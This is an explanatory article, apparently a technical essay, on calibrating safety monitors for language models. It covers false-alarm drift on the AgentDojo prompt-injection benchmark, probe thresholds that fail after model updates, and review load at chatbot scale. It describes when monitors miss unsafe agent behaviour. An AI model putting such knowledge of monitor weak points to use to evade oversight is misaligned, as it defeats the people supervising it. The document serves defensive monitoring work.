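The threshold failed to transfer on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent finds malicious instructions in its tools' output. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Gao calibrated the 10% setting on 100 safe cases and tested on different user tasks. Two monitors raised false alarms on 14 and 15 of 75 cases, or 19% and 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%, so the new tasks probably differed in a way that raised the false alarm rate. At the 5% setting, another probe with an AUC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

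Gao counted an alarm for a case if any of its ten attempts raised one, and the choice of unit changes the result greatly. If each of n checks on a harmless task raises a false alarm independently with probability p, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A threshold calibrated on single steps of short tasks will raise more alarms per task as tasks get longer, even if the scores of individual steps don't change. The operator can avoid this by calibrating on the highest score in each harmless task, using tasks as long as those in deployment.

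One calibrated threshold can still be a sensible design. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares ways of getting statistical guarantees while a model writes. It finds that a single threshold on a safety signal is simple and effective, but that the signal's quality limits the monitor's performance. The guarantee also needs enough independent examples. A 5% threshold with 95% confidence requires 59 safe calibration cases, and Gao had 23 on a benchmark of web tasks, so Gao set no threshold.

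### A new model behind an old monitor

A monitor that takes activations as input can also fail when the company updates the model, even if the users stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on labelled harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. They then replaced the model with a newer version and kept the probe and threshold. They tested 18 combinations of update and dataset, using 16 updates of public models.

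| Update | AUC | False alarms | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to instruction-following model | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 1% → about 0.06% | 74% → 37% |
| OLMo-2, one late training step | 0.986 → 0.986 | 1% → about 1% | 83% → 84% |

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so a company that checked only the AUC after each update would have missed these changes. Eight of the ten doublings or larger increases came from the nine combinations in the first half of the study, where nearly all updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one. The second half used newer releases and later training steps, but it also used a different prompt format, so it is unclear which difference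 led to fewer large increases.

Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores explain most of the change in the false alarm rate. For example, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean gives 1% false alarms. If an update raises the mean by 0.5 old standard deviations and the standard deviation by 20%, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the new mean, and the rate rises to about 6%. Predictions made this way were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90% of 63 cases chosen in advance, compared with 73% for predictions that used only the change in the mean.

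A company can check whether a new model has changed a monitor's false-alarm rate, using no labels beyond the harmless prompts it already has. It runs those prompts through the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimates the new rate from a Gaussian curve with those values. Across all layers examined in the first half of the study, this check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and correctly passed 90% of the other cases. A rule based on the AUC caught 2%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the distance that limits how far a false-alarm rate can move, caught 97% but correctly passed only 54% of the other cases. It passed fewer because it reacts to differences anywhere in the distribution.

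Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%. This repair is much easier than in a factory, where moving a microphone makes the old recordings useless for calibration. After a model update, the old prompts are still valid inputs, so the company can score them again. The stored prompts do not help if the users have changed too. The reset restores only the false-alarm rate. In the first row of the table, detection fell back from 79% to 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update.

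### Ten million conversations a day

Small changes in a monitor's false-alarm rate matter a great deal at the scale of a popular chatbot. At ten million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% sends 10,000 harmless conversations to reviewers, and a rate of 1% sends 100,000. At two minutes each, daily review time grows from about 330 hours to 3,300. If 100 conversations a day are really harmful and the monitor catches 80 of them, about one alarm in 126 is real at the lower rate and one in 1,251 at the higher rate.

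Anthropic uses classifiers to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several such systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic when run without blocking anything. An earlier system had refused 0.38%. At ten million conversations a day, these rates would mean 5,000 and 38,000 conversations. The 0.05% is encouraging evidence that thresholds can hold up on live traffic, though it is an overall rate and may hide higher rates in some languages or in long conversations.

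These systems all learn from labelled, partly synthetic examples. The newer ones work in two stages, which also limits the harm of a false alarm. In one version, a cheap classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a better classifier, which makes the decision. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the running cost. If a harmless shift doubled the share sent to the second stage, the total cost would rise by about 23%, but users would notice nothing as long as the second stage still recognized the extra conversations as harmless.

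The overall false-alarm rate can also rise tenfold because of a small slice of traffic. Suppose 2% of the ten million conversations are very long, and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on the others and 44% on these, like one of the Gemini probes. The long conversations produce 88,000 false alarms and the rest 9,800, for an overall rate of almost 1%. An operator who saw only the total might raise the threshold for all traffic, which would reduce detection on the 98% where the false-alarm rate was still 0.1%.

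Operators should keep the threshold fixed and report false alarms by language, length, type of task and model version. Confirming a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless conversations in each group, even if none of them raises an alarm, but a large deployment can easily supply that many for most groups. Hardly any labelling is needed, because when harm is rare, the share of all conversations that raise an alarm is nearly equal to the false-alarm rate.

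Fresh data is also the best basis for a new threshold, provided someone has checked that it is harmless. Shire and Kim tried a method that instead keeps the threshold at the same percentile of scores on unlabelled live prompts. It worked when 1% of the prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the method raised the threshold, and detection fell to 21–23% on one of the two datasets. Sensor-stream detectors that retrain on everything below the threshold similarly risk learning to treat a fault as normal.

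A sudden jump in alarms may come from a harmless shift or an attack, and the cause can't be determined from the count alone. Rescoring the stored harmless prompts is a quick first test. If they raise more alarms than before, the model or the monitor has changed. Otherwise, the traffic has changed, and someone has to read a random sample of the new alarms. If 100 sampled alarms contain no harmful conversation, at most about 3% of all the alarms are harmful, with 95% confidence. Out of 100,000 alarms, that could still be about 3,000 harmful ones, so the operator should read more of them before raising the threshold to shorten the queue.
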